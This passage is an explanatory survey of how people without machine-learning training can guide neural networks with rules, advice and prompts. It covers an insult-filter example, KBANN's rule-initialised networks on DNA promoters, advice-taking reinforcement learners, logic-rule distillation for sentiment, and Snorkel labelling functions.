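# Guiding neural networks with rules and prompts written by non-experts

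## Teaching a machine by rules and by examples

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. Such networks underlie today's chatbots, image generators and coding assistants. People usually change what a network does by training it on more examples, but they can also write down what they know, as rules, instructions or principles, for the network to use. In 1958 the American computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a program whose behaviour people could improve just by telling it things. People who type instructions to a chatbot now do something similar, and most of them have no training in machine learning. It is less clear what their written knowledge adds to examples, how well they can supply it, and whether it makes a network easier to understand and correct.

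### Networks, weights and prompts

A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on a high value if the total exceeds a threshold. For example, a unit might have two inputs, A and B, where 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, with both weights set to 2 and a threshold of 3. If only one input is 1, the total is 2 and the unit stays off. If both are 1, the total is 4 and the unit switches on, so it computes "A and B". Large networks have billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of them contribute.

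Training sets the network's weights using labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with the answer a person wants, such as a reader's comment with the verdict "remove". The training program runs each input through the network, compares the output with the label, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a great many examples. In the process, the network develops intermediate features that no programmer wrote. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image model whose first layers may learn to detect edges and whose deeper layers combine them into faces.

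A rule is a general statement, written by a person, of what to conclude or do under given conditions. A prompt is text that someone gives a language model (a network trained on large amounts of text to produce text) when using it. The prompt steers the model's output without changing its weights. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) accordingly counts weights as part of the model and a user's prompt as run-time data. A prompt can contain rules, labelled examples or both.

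### A filter for insults

A volunteer who moderates comments on a local news site might want a filter that removes insults but keeps comments that quote an insult, because readers often repeat one to object to it. The filter should remove "You are an idiot" but keep "Calling the mayor an idiot won't mend the road."

Philosophers of language call this the difference between using words and mentioning them. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied it in replies that oppose hate speech and misinformation, which often repeat the phrases they reject. They point out that informal writing online often lacks the quotation marks that would signal a mention, so a filter that looks for them will miss many of the comments the volunteer wants to keep. Large platforms face the same problem. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility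 of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) ran trained classifiers on tweets from a single day in 2022 and found that they misclassified tweets quoting or mentioning hate as hateful.

Three measures describe how well such a filter works. Suppose 20 of 100 comments are insults that the volunteer wants removed. The filter removes 25 comments, of which 15 are insults and 10 are quotations or otherwise harmless.

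- Precision is the share of removed comments that deserved removal: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- Recall is the share of insults that the filter caught: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 67%.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure. A filter with perfect precision that caught only one insult in ten would have an F1 of 18%, where an ordinary average would be 55%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 85% here, but a filter that removed nothing would reach 80%. Google's guide for developers advises against relying on accuracy when one class is rare, as hateful posts are. Tonneau and colleagues put them at 0.29% of tweets, so a filter that never flagged anything would be right more than 99.7% of the time.

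Precision and recall also trade off against each other. Many classifiers give each comment a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which comments are removed. A lower cutoff catches more insults but also more innocent comments. Tonneau and colleagues found no cutoff that gave both high precision and high recall on their 540,000 hand-labelled tweets.

### Being told and being shown

The volunteer could write rules for her filter or label comments for it. Towell and Shavlik, in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the same choice for a teacher whose student has never seen some class of objects. The teacher can define the class by stating which features matter and how they combine, or show the student many objects and say only whether each one belongs. They call the first method "learning by being told", and they find fault with both. Rules for real tasks are hardly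 ever complete and correct, and once there are thousands of them, it is difficult to predict how changing one will affect the rest. Examples tend to fail on exceptions, which may be scarce or absent even in a large collection. Quotations of insults are such exceptions. A network trained on a thousand insults and a thousand ordinary remarks might have seen only three quotations, and would probably treat the insulting word as decisive.

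A single rule can fix a filter's decision for many inputs at once. Suppose the filter receives each comment only as the answers to ten yes/no questions, including whether it contains an insulting word (A), addresses another reader (B) or quotes somebody (C). There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs. The rule "if A and B, remove" applies whatever the other eight answers are, so it fixes the decision for 2⁸ = 256 inputs. A labelled example, taken by itself, fixes the decision for one. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible filters, one for every way of marking each input "keep" or "remove". A single label halves the number of filters that remain possible, while the rule halves it 256 times.

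This understates what examples can convey, because a learner generalises from them. If the learner already assumes that the rule is a single list of features a comment must have or lack, four examples are enough to convey the same rule: two removed comments that share A and B and differ on all eight other features, a kept comment with A but not B, and a kept comment with B but not A. But someone has to supply that assumption and choose the examples carefully, since comments labelled in the order they arrive may include no such set.

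A false rule also misclassifies many inputs at once. "If A and B, remove" ignores C, and 128 of the 256 inputs it covers are quotations. It would wrongly remove "He called you an idiot and he owes you an apology", which has an insulting word, addresses another reader and quotes somebody. A wrong label misclassifies only one input, at least until the learner generalises from it. A single edit to the rule, though, corrects all 128: "if A and B and not C, remove". These are counts of possible inputs, not comments, so the 128 might account for two comments a year on the volunteer's site or for most of what her filter removes.

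Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell*, compared how well the two methods teach people. Participants played an online game in pairs, with eight kinds of object that differed in colour, shape and fill. Some kinds won a point and others lost one, and only the teacher could see which. Some teachers sent chat messages, while others could only replay the level as the learner watched. After ten rounds, the learners who had received messages knew the values of more objects, and their advantage was larger when the rules were more complex. Learners who had only watched tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one.

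In a second experiment the researchers hid colour, shape and fill from some teachers, who could still see which individual objects scored. These teachers' messages were far less effective because they had to describe positions on the screen, while demonstrations worked about as well as before. So the advantage of language depended on teacher and learner having words for the same features. The game used three features and purely logical rules, which makes it very different from filtering reader comments, but the same condition probably applies there. For example, the rule "Keep quotations" is only useful to a filter that can recognise a quotation.

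### What people know but cannot say

Some judgements can't be put into usable words. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the standard example of people recognising faces without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up as "we can know more than we can tell". Labelled examples get round the problem. *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, by the economist Autor (2014), describes how a machine that learns from human examples infers the rules that people apply but don't explicitly understand. The volunteer sees at once that "nice work, genius" under a report of a botched repair is an insult. She would struggle to write a rule that flags it but not sincere praise, but she could label 200 such comments in an afternoon.

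Tonneau and colleagues note that even trained annotators agree only moderately on what counts as hate speech, and a network trained on their labels also learns from their disagreements.

The column mainly criticizes the opposite habit, making machines learn from data what people could simply have told them. It cites a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are short and known. The comment filter needs both sorts of knowledge. The volunteer can state her policy of keeping quotations in a sentence, but she recognizes the sarcasm in "genius" without being able to explain how. It seems wasteful to make her teach the policy through hundreds of labels, and hopeless to make her write rules for the sarcasm.

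### Who counts as a non-expert

A non-expert here is anyone without training in machine learning, which includes three quite different groups. Specialists in other fields, such as biologists or doctors, know facts that the training data may lack, and often belong to professions that already write their knowledge down. Ordinary users know what they want from the system and can see whether they got it. Members of the public may never use the system but can have views on how it should treat people, which matters when a developer asks for them. Evidence about one group is weak evidence about another. For example, we can't expect people planning a holiday to write good prompts just because doctors can write sound diagnostic rules. The volunteer is an ordinary user, though she has gained a little specialist knowledge from some years of moderating.

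Burges, Hart and colleagues (2016), in *A Base Camp for Scaling AI*, argued that machine learning makes poor use of people when it asks them only for labels. Someone who labels a sentence can usually also explain why they read it that way, and why another sentence is ambiguous. The Microsoft researchers built a system that people without machine-learning training can teach by writing and editing language patterns. The task was to detect whether someone talking to Cortana, the company's voice assistant, meant to buy something. On a thousand labelled utterances, the patterns did as well as a statistical system, and the complete model fitted on one readable page. Although this was only one narrow task, the result shows that a fluent speaker can contribute more than labels.

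### Where written knowledge can enter

There are four places to put the volunteer's rule about quotations.

A rule can go into the network's starting weights. Someone translates it into units and weights before training begins, much like the "A and B" unit above, and training on examples then adjusts them. Towell and Shavlik's system, KBANN, works this way. A rule can also go into the training signal, which is whatever training rewards or penalises. Someone might use the rule to label thousands of comments automatically, or add a penalty each time the network removes a quotation. Both methods usually require a specialist in machine learning, and changing the rule means training the network again.

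The rule can also go into the model's input at the time of use. The volunteer types "remove insults, but keep comments that quote an insult" into a prompt, and the model receives this rule along with each comment. She can rewrite the rule in a minute, but she gives up any guarantee about how the model will interpret it.

Finally, the rule can be put in a rule engine, a program outside the network that applies explicit rules by logic. The network estimates whether a comment contains an insult and whether it quotes one, and the engine removes the comment if the network finds an insult but no quotation. Researchers call this combination a neuro-symbolic system. The engine follows the rule exactly, but it will still wrongly remove a comment that quotes an insult if the network misses the quotation.

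Earlier surveys use different categories for where knowledge can enter the learning process. *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) lists the training data, the hypothesis set (the range of solutions open to the learner), the learning algorithm and the final hypothesis, which is the trained model. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) uses the same four, with existing knowledge used at the last stage to check or post-process the model's output. Neither list includes instructions supplied with the input, which are the kind the volunteer is most likely to write.

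### Legibility and controllability

People often hope that written rules will make a network easier to understand and easier to correct, but these are separate properties. Legibility is how well a person can tell from a system what its decision is based on. Controllability is how reliably a change in what a person writes changes the system's behaviour as intended.

Suppose the volunteer's filter is a set of 2,000 hand-written rules, and a log records which rules led to each removal. The filter is legible, since she can trace any verdict, but it may still be hard to control. She adds an exception for quotations, it interacts with forty other rules, and the filter starts to miss insults that somebody has put in quotation marks. Now suppose she prompts a language model instead. She adds a sentence about quotations, runs the same few hundred comments again, and finds that the filter keeps the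 quotations and still removes the insults. In that respect the filter is controllable, but she cannot tell what its verdicts are based on. The model may distinguish using an insult from mentioning one, or it may respond to phrases like "he said".

Burges and colleagues distinguished interpretability from the similar idea of "correctability", the ability to fix an error while introducing few or no new ones. They thought interpretability was helpful for correctability but perhaps not necessary. They also warned that the usual remedy, adding labelled examples and retraining, can cause errors in cases the system previously got right.

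A prompt can mislead the volunteer who wrote it because it is easy to read, yet the model's verdicts may not depend on what it says. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this by giving four models the same texts under different written criteria. One criterion concerned whether the author endorsed harm, and another whether the text contained usable instructions for it. On texts where these two called for opposite verdicts, GPT-5.2 got both right between 17% and 53% of the time, depending on the dataset. Guessing each verdict at random would get both right 25% of the time. The models also often flagged quoted language under a criterion that exempted most quotations, which is almost exactly the volunteer's problem.

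The verdicts that study treated as correct came from formulas applied to another model's scores. On a sample of 200 texts, they matched the majority of five human annotators 84% of the time for the criterion about endorsement and 98% for the one about instructions, so some of the apparent failures may be errors in those verdicts. Newer models have also replaced the ones Zhang and colleagues tested. The volunteer can still use the method by changing the sentence about quotations to its opposite, running the same comments again, and counting how many verdicts change.

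## Rules built into a network's starting weights, 1958 to 2004

In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1958) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by telling it things, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked. He argued that a program could learn only things that someone could also tell it. Neural networks seemed unpromising to him in this respect, because a change in behaviour that takes one sentence to describe, such as following a new principle in draughts, has no simple counterpart in a network's connections.

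His example was a trip to the airport. The program holds facts such as "I am at my desk", "my desk is at home" and "my car is at home". It also holds general rules, such as "if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z", and rules about where one can walk or drive. Given the goal of being at the airport, the program would deduce from 16 such statements that walking to the car and then driving would achieve the goal, and issue the command to start walking.

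McCarthy wanted people to instruct the program mainly by describing the situation, as they do with each other, whereas programmers mainly write commands. The order of descriptions matters less than the order of commands, so afterthoughts are easier to add, and the person needs to know less about the program's current state. But he wrote all 16 statements himself in formal logic, and the first fact was "at(I, desk)". He had only a tentative account of how the program would find the relevant statements among all those it stored, and he had not yet begun to write the program.

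The closest thing people built was the expert system, a program that applies a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. Expert systems often performed impressively within their speciality, but they took a lot of work to build and maintain, because somebody had to write a rule for every exception and the rules interacted. McCarthy, in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, called them "brittle", meaning difficult to extend beyond their original scope. By about 1990 several research groups were trying to reduce this work by having a program use examples to correct rough rules.

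### From rules to a network

Towell and Shavlik, at the University of Wisconsin, designed KBANN for this purpose. The network it builds from a person's rules gives the same verdicts as the rules until training begins. KBANN works in five stages:

1. **Rewriting.** Where several rules lead to the same conclusion, the program gives each rule an intermediate conclusion of its own.
2. **Mapping.** Each conclusion becomes a unit, each basic fact becomes an input, and each condition in a rule becomes a link with a large weight.
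3. **Filling in.** The program adds inputs that a specialist thinks relevant but no rule mentions, and extra units if the user asks for them. It then links every unit to all the units in the layer below, giving the new links a weight of zero. They have no effect at first, but training can strengthen them.
4. **Perturbing.** The program adds a tiny random number to every weight. Without this, units with identical links would receive identical adjustments and could never come to do different jobs.
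5. **Training.** The program trains the network on labelled examples by backpropagation, the standard method, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how much each weight should change.

For the rule "A if B, C and D are true and E is false", KBANN gives the links from B, C and D a weight of 4 and the link from E a weight of −4. It sets the bias of the unit for A, which acts as a threshold, to (P − ½) × 4, where P is the number of conditions that must be true. Here P is 3, so the bias is 10, halfway between the total input of 12 when the rule holds and 8 when one condition is not met.

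Training needs units whose output changes gradually rather than switching on or off, so a KBANN unit's output, or activation, is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Here x is the unit's net input, which is the weighted total of its inputs minus the bias.

| Case | Weighted total | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C and D true, E false | 12 | 2 | 0.88 |
| B and C true, D and E false | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
| B, C, D and E all true | 8 | −2 | 0.12 |
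| All four false | 0 | −10 | 0.00005 |

The volunteer's rule, "remove if the comment has an insulting word and addresses another reader and does not quote somebody", would become a unit with weights of 4, 4 and −4 and a bias of 6. If any one of several conditions is enough for the conclusion, the bias is 2, so a single true condition gives a net input of 4 − 2 = 2.

The rewriting stage gives each rule its own intermediate unit, so that a conclusion can't be switched on by a combination of conditions that no rule allows. Suppose a conclusion follows from conditions 1 to 3 together, or from conditions 4 to 7 together. If all seven fed a single unit with weights of 4, its bias would have to be below 12 for the first rule to work. But then any three of the seven conditions would switch the unit on, including combinations that neither rule allows.

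Starting from rules also makes training harder. An ordinary network starts with random weights and uncertain outputs, whereas a KBANN network starts with confident outputs, even where the rules are wrong. When error is measured in the usual way, as the squared difference between output and label, the weight adjustments include the factor a(1 − a), where a is the activation. For an output of 0.02, that factor is about 0.02, so a network with confident but wrong outputs hardly changes. Towell and Shavlik instead used cross-entropy, which removes the factor.

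KBANN accepts a much narrower range of statements than McCarthy had in mind. Its rules can't contain variables, which excludes his general rule about x, y and z, and they can't express that a conclusion is only probable.

### Recognising promoters in DNA

Towell and Shavlik's best-known test concerned promoters, short stretches of DNA just before a gene, where a protein attaches to begin reading the gene. The data consisted of 53 promoters from the bacterium *E. coli* and 53 other sequences, each a string of 57 letters drawn from A, C, G and T.

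The 14 rules require a promoter to have a "contact" region and a "conformation" region. Contact requires suitable patterns about 35 and about 10 letters before the gene. The rules list four alternative patterns for each of these places, such as TTGACA starting 36 letters before the gene. The knowledge came from published research in biology, but Michiel Noordewier, a member of the Wisconsin machine-learning group, wrote it as logical rules.

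Applied strictly, the rules classified every sequence, including all 53 promoters, as "not a promoter", so they were right half the time.

The researchers used leave-one-out testing, in which they trained a network on 105 sequences, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every sequence. *A Framework for Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1992) reports that KBANN made 4 errors in the 106 tests, and a network trained by plain backpropagation from random weights made 8. A biologist's hand-tuned method for finding promoters made 12, and ID3, a program that learns decision trees, made 19.

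KBANN classified four more sequences correctly than plain backpropagation did. Towell and Shavlik repeated the test with eleven orderings of the examples and ten sets of starting weights, and found the difference statistically significant. The repeats all used the same 106 sequences, so they are good evidence that the difference wasn't due to chance in training, but much weaker evidence that KBANN would do better on other promoters.

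The advantage was far larger when examples were scarce. In a separate test, the researchers set aside 26 sequences and trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 80. KBANN's error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than plain backpropagation's with small training sets, and about four points lower with all 80 sequences. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while plain backpropagation needed more than 50. Shavlik suggests treating the written rules as equivalent to a certain number of examples.

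A second DNA task, with 3,190 examples, was to find splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous material out of a gene's message. Noordewier had again taken the rules from the literature, and they included few useful intermediate conclusions. KBANN led by about 20 points on small training sets but trailed by two points on the largest. Towell and Shavlik's explanation for the deficit is that the rules may keep a network from reaching solutions very different from the ones they describe.

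To find out how good the rules had to be, the researchers randomly damaged the promoter rules and trained networks built from them. Extra conditions did little harm, and KBANN still beat plain backpropagation with one irrelevant condition for every two real ones. Shavlik reports that KBANN could also tolerate losing about a quarter of the conditions, but only about a tenth of the rules. Reversing conditions, so that a rule demanded the opposite of what it should, did the most damage, and KBANN did worse than plain backpropagation when 30% were reversed.

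This pattern makes sense because training can weaken the link for an irrelevant condition, but has to find a missing condition among hundreds of links that start near zero. Towell and Shavlik advise rule-writers to include anything that might be useful and leave out anything that might be plainly false. This is encouraging for specialists who know their subject but can't say exactly which details matter.

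The researchers also investigated why the rules helped. A network with the same shape as KBANN's but random starting weights did no better than an ordinary one. Another kind of network, with links mainly from the inputs used in the rules, achieved some of KBANN's improvement but not all of it. The rules therefore helped both by identifying which parts of the sequence to look at and by supplying intermediate conclusions, though the conclusions helped only if the starting weights expressed them.

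### How much the rules already contained

The promoter data became a popular test for systems that combine rules with examples, and most papers described the original rules as 50% accurate. Ortega's *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory* showed that this figure was misleading. Without using any learning, Ortega dropped the conformation requirement, which has weak support in biology, and allowed each remaining pattern to miss a fixed number of letters.

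| Reading of the rules | Promoters missed | Other sequences flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 53 | 0 | 50.0% |
| No conformation, exact match | 49 | 0 | 53.8% |
| One letter may differ | 28 | 0 | 73.6% |
| Two letters may differ | 6 | 1 | 93.4% |
| Three letters may differ | 0 | 16 | 84.9% |
| Four letters may differ | 0 | 44 | 58.5% |

Ortega also tried all 388,800 ways of setting a separate tolerance for each pattern. The best settings classified 103 of the 106 sequences correctly (97.2%), and a random setting averaged 76.5%. The biologists' knowledge was evidently good, but it probably described what promoters typically look like, and translating it into strict logic had turned every typical feature into a requirement.

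The 93.4% isn't directly comparable with KBANN's results, because Ortega picked the best tolerance using the same sequences on which he measured accuracy. But he also had a program choose the tolerance from training examples and tested it on other sequences. With 85 training examples, it was right 92.5% of the time. Towell and Shavlik report the same accuracy for KBANN after training on 80 examples. The test sets differed, but setting one number seems to have worked about as well as adjusting thousands of weights.

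Ortega's two changes drew partly on earlier learning systems. KBANN had learned to ignore the conformation rules and to accept partial matches, and another system had also discarded the conformation rules, with a specialist's approval. These results made it much easier to see that the rules were too strict. Still, the promoter test is weak evidence that a task like this needs a neural network, because a rule-writer who could specify "roughly this pattern" would have got most of the benefit immediately.

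### Why the units lose their meaning

Before training, a KBANN network is unusually easy to interpret. One unit stands for "contact", another for "the pattern at minus 35", and the large weights show which conditions each depends on. But backpropagation only reduces errors in the final output, and it will change what an intermediate unit responds to whenever that helps. If the rules omit some variety of promoter, the network can only adjust by altering existing units, because KBANN cannot add units during training. The "minus 35" unit may then come to stand partly for something else. A concept can also end up spread over several units, none of which means anything by itself.

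One remedy is to penalise weights for moving away from their original values. A weight that has moved by d adds d²/(1 + d²) to the error, multiplied by a constant that sets the penalty's strength. Before that multiplication, a move of 0.1 adds about 0.01, a move of 1 adds 0.5 and a move of 3 adds 0.9, and no move adds more than 1. Three weights that each move by 1 therefore add more to the error than one weight that moves by 3. This favours a few large changes and keeps most of the network as the rule-writer left it. Towell and Shavlik tried the penalty but didn't use it in the tests described above. KBANN also lets the user mark a rule as a definition, which keeps training from changing that rule's weights.

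The other remedy is to let training change the weights and then turn the trained network back into rules. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with a method called NofM, which looks for rules of the form "if at least N of these M conditions are true". It groups the links into each unit by similar weight, replaces each weight with its group's average, and discards groups that cannot affect the outcome. It then readjusts the biases and writes the remaining groups as rules.

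In their illustration, a unit has a bias of about 11 and seven incoming links. The links from A, C and F have weights averaging 6.1, and the other four average 1.1. If only one of A, C and F is active, the total is at most 6.1 + 4 × 1.1 = 10.5, which is too low to activate the unit. If two are active, the total is at least 12.2, which is enough. The four weak links never change the result, so the unit reduces to the rule "if 2 of A, C and F, then Z".

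On the promoter task, NofM turned a network with about 3,000 links into rules that fit on less than a page. On sequences outside the training set, these rules were at least as accurate as the network. They were also more accurate than those of EITHER, a system that corrects written rules directly, without turning them into a network. The extracted rules dropped the conformation requirement and allowed imperfect matches, so a biologist could have learned from them what was wrong with the original rules.

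The rules are hard to read, however. One rule for the region at minus 35 counts how many letters match each of four patterns, multiplies the counts by 4.0, 1.5, 0.5 and −1.5, and requires the sum to exceed 10. The researchers admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky", and they judged comprehensibility by inspecting the rules, without testing them on biologists. NofM also depends on the units staying close to their original meanings during training. Towell and Shavlik confirmed this for their own networks, but the method does not work on networks that started from random weights.

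### Advice from an observer

With KBANN, a person writes all the rules before training begins. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) adapted the technique so that a person could watch a program learn and offer advice at any time. The program used reinforcement learning, in which a learner tries out actions and gradually learns which to choose from the rewards and penalties it receives, without labelled examples. A neural network estimates the future reward from each action available in a situation, and the learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

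When the observer gives a piece of advice, the system translates it into units and links, much as KBANN does, and inserts them into this network. The advice then raises or lowers the estimates for certain actions. Later rewards adjust the new weights along with the others, so the advice doesn't have to be exactly right. Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice significantly increased the learner's rewards at whatever stage of training it was given, and that further advice could increase them again.

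This is closer to McCarthy's picture of a person improving a program by talking to it. But the observer had to write the advice as commands in a simple programming language, and McCarthy had hoped to get away from commands. Someone who knew the task well but had never programmed would have needed help.

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (2004), Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues wanted their learners to accept the advice in English. The learners played part of a simulated match from RoboCup, a robot football competition. Three "keepers" tried to keep the ball for as long as possible in a 20-metre square while two "takers" tried to win it. A keeper with the ball could hold it or pass to either teammate.

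The researchers kept the advice outside the learned part of the system. The learner estimates a value for each action, and a separate advice unit adds 2 to the value of any action the advice recommends in the current situation, or subtracts 2 if the advice is against it. Suppose the learned values are 10 for holding and 11 for passing. Advice to hold raises the value of holding to 12, so the player holds. If holding turns out badly, its learned value can fall until it cancels the bonus. However, Kuhlmann and colleagues still listed unlearning bad advice as a future improvement in their slides on the project. The advice stays readable because training never alters it, but this doesn't make the learned values any easier to interpret.

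They tested four pieces of advice, with five training runs for each:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if no opponent is there.
- Pass to a teammate if the path to them is clear.
- Do not pass along the edge of the field.

The first two pieces of advice clearly helped the keepers hold the ball longer, the third helped somewhat less, and the fourth made no consistent difference. None of the first three noticeably sped up the players' learning, and the researchers were surprised that the first did not. Combinations of advice usually beat no advice but did worse than single pieces, possibly because when two pieces recommend different actions, both actions gain 2 and the advice cancels out. A person who adds a second sensible instruction could therefore weaken the first without warning. The same problem made large expert systems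 hard to maintain.

The English half of the project was a separate translator. Networks could not yet read English rules directly, so it converted each sentence into CLang, the formal language that RoboCup coaches use to instruct teams, by replacing one phrase at a time. In "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10", it turned "player 2 has the ball" into a formal condition, then "pass to player 10" into a formal action, and then joined the two into a rule. A learning program worked out such replacements from pairs of English and CLang statements. The translator got about a third of new sentences completely right and most of the others mostly right, so an ordinary user would have had to check most of the translations, which means reading CLang.

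The researchers had not yet connected the two halves. They wrote the four pieces of advice themselves, as "first thoughts" after watching the players, and gave them to the learner in CLang. They also wrote the English sentences, by translating 500 statements that teams had written in CLang for a coaching competition.

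## Rules that label data or constrain training, 2008 to 2019

KBANN's rules determined the network's structure, with a unit for each conclusion. By the 2010s most researchers used standard designs with many layers, whose units have no assigned meaning, so there was no obvious place to put a rule. Some researchers instead used rules during training, either to penalize outputs that conflicted with them or to label data. The network can then have any structure, and it learns the rules, if at all, through the same training as everything else.

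### Correcting a model's guesses

Penalising outputs that conflict with a rule began with statistical models of language that were not neural networks. Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010), in *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, illustrate the idea with a program that learns to mark words as nouns, verbs and so on from sentences that mostly have no labels. A person knows that every sentence should have at least one verb, but the model relates each word's tag only to the word itself and the previous word's tag, so it cannot represent a rule about the whole sentence.

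Posterior regularization applies the rule to the model's guesses and leaves the model itself alone. Training alternates between two steps. The program looks at all the sets of guesses that satisfy the rule and finds the one closest to the model's current guesses. It then adjusts the model to fit these corrected guesses. Over many rounds, this maximises

J(θ) = L(θ) − KL(Q ‖ p)

where L(θ) measures how well the model with parameters θ explains the data, Q is the set of guesses that satisfy the rule, and KL is a measure of how far the model's own guesses, p, are from the nearest member of Q.

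The rule only has to hold on average, so a model that gives a sentence a 50% chance of having two verbs and a 50% chance of having none satisfies "at least one verb". A model can also satisfy the rule on its training sentences and break it on new ones. Ganchev and colleagues therefore suggest sometimes correcting the model's guesses again during use, which improved some of their results.

### The sentiment of "A but B"

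In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) adapted this method to neural networks. Their main test was classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used one rule, that a sentence of the form "A but B" has the same sentiment as B.

At each training step, the program builds a "teacher" by adjusting the network's current verdicts to fit the rule. The network is the "student", and it learns from both the teacher and the labels. The teacher's probability for a verdict y is

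q(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−Cλ(1 − r(y)))

The term p(y) is the student's probability for verdict y, and r(y) measures, from 0 to 1, how well that verdict satisfies the rule. The symbol λ is the person's confidence in the rule, and C sets the strength of all rules together. The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. In the film-review test, λ was 1 and C was 6.

To find r, the program runs the student on clause B alone. If b is the student's probability that B is positive, then r is (1 + b)/2 for the verdict "positive" and (2 − b)/2 for "negative". Suppose the sentence is "The acting is superb, but the story never gets going". Because of the word "superb", the student gives the whole sentence a 70% chance of being positive, but it gives "the story never gets going" only a 10% chance.

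| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Student's probability, p | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Fit with the rule, r | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| exp(−6(1 − r)) | 0.067 | 0.741 |
| p × exp(−6(1 − r)) | 0.047 | 0.222 |
| Teacher's probability, q | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The rule reversed the verdict only because the student had classified B correctly. With b at 0.5, r would be 0.75 for both verdicts and the rule would change nothing. If the student had classified B as praise, the teacher would have been more wrong than the student.

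The student then adjusts its weights to reduce a mixed loss:

(1 − π) × ℓ(label, p) + π × ℓ(q, p)

The function ℓ measures the gap between a target and the student's output, and π is the weight given to the teacher. Hu and colleagues set π to 1 − 0.95ᵗ in round t, so the teacher's weight is 5% in round 1 and about 40% in round 10, by which time the student's predictions are good enough to be worth correcting. With the loss they used, this is the same as training on a weighted average of the label and the teacher's output. If the label for the example sentence is "negative", the target in round 10 is a 7% chance of "positive" (0.4 × 0.17). If the label is "positive", the target is 67% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.17), so the rule weakens a label that contradicts it without reversing it. For an unlabelled sentence, training can use the teacher's part of the loss alone.

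On the film-review test, accuracy rose from 87.2% without the rule to 88.8% for the student and 89.3% for the teacher. The gains were smaller on two other sets of reviews, at 0.4 and 1.0 points for the teacher. Hu and colleagues also tried rules for finding names in news text, such as the rule that items in the same list are probably the same kind of thing. These rules raised F1 from 89.55 to 89.93 for the student and 91.18 for the teacher, so most of the improvement required applying the rules again at the time of use.

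### Repeating the test a hundred times

A network's final accuracy depends partly on luck because its starting weights are random. Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, trained the plain network 100 times on whole sentences and got accuracies from 83.5% to 87.2%, a range wider than any gain Hu and colleagues had reported. They then ran the published code 100 times for each version of the method and averaged the results.

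| Use of the rule | Accuracy, all test sentences | Accuracy, "A but B" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| During training only | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| After training only | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Both | 88.77% | 89.13% |

The total gain was 1.1 points, about half of what Hu and colleagues had found, and nearly all of it came from using the rule to correct the trained network's predictions. On the "A but B" sentences, this correction added about nine points and training with the teacher added about two, so the student network had learned little of the rule, even though the rule was useful.

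Krishna and colleagues also tried ELMo, which represents each word according to its context and had already been trained on millions of ordinary sentences. In networks trained only on whole sentences, ELMo raised accuracy on "A but B" sentences from 78.7% to 86.5% without any rule. Using the rule to correct the predictions of the network without ELMo raised accuracy only to 83.4%, and adding the correction to ELMo made no significant difference. ELMo had evidently learned most of what the rule expresses from its training text.

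Nine people also rated each of these sentences. Applying the rule lowered average accuracy on the sentences whose sentiment was clearest, so it helped mainly where readers were unsure. *Feature Extraction Functions for Neural Logic Rule Learning* (2020) found that using the rule lowered a network's performance on product reviews. "The sentiment follows B" is a very simple and plausible rule, but it held less generally than its authors had expected.

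### Rules that vote on labels

Hu and colleagues had 6,920 labelled sentences for training. The volunteer with the comment filter has thousands of old comments but no such labelled set. *Data Programming* (2016) introduced a way to turn rules into training labels, and Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built a complete system around it in *Snorkel*. The general approach is called weak supervision because the labels take little effort to produce and are often wrong.

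In *Snorkel*, the user writes labelling functions, each of which looks at an example and either votes for a label or abstains. One function helps find sentences that say a chemical causes a disease. If the word "causes" appears between the two names, the function votes "true" when the chemical comes first and "false" when the disease does. Otherwise it abstains. To settle the frequent conflicts between functions, Snorkel estimates each function's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, without using any true labels.

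This sounds impossible, but three rules are enough to show how it works. Suppose the volunteer collects 1,000 comments that contain an insulting word. About half are insults and half quote one. She writes three rules, each of which votes on every comment:

- The reporting rule votes "keep" if the comment contains "called" or "said", and otherwise "remove".
- The "you" rule votes "remove" if the comment contains "you", and otherwise "keep".
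- The exclamation rule votes "remove" if there is an exclamation mark, and otherwise "keep".

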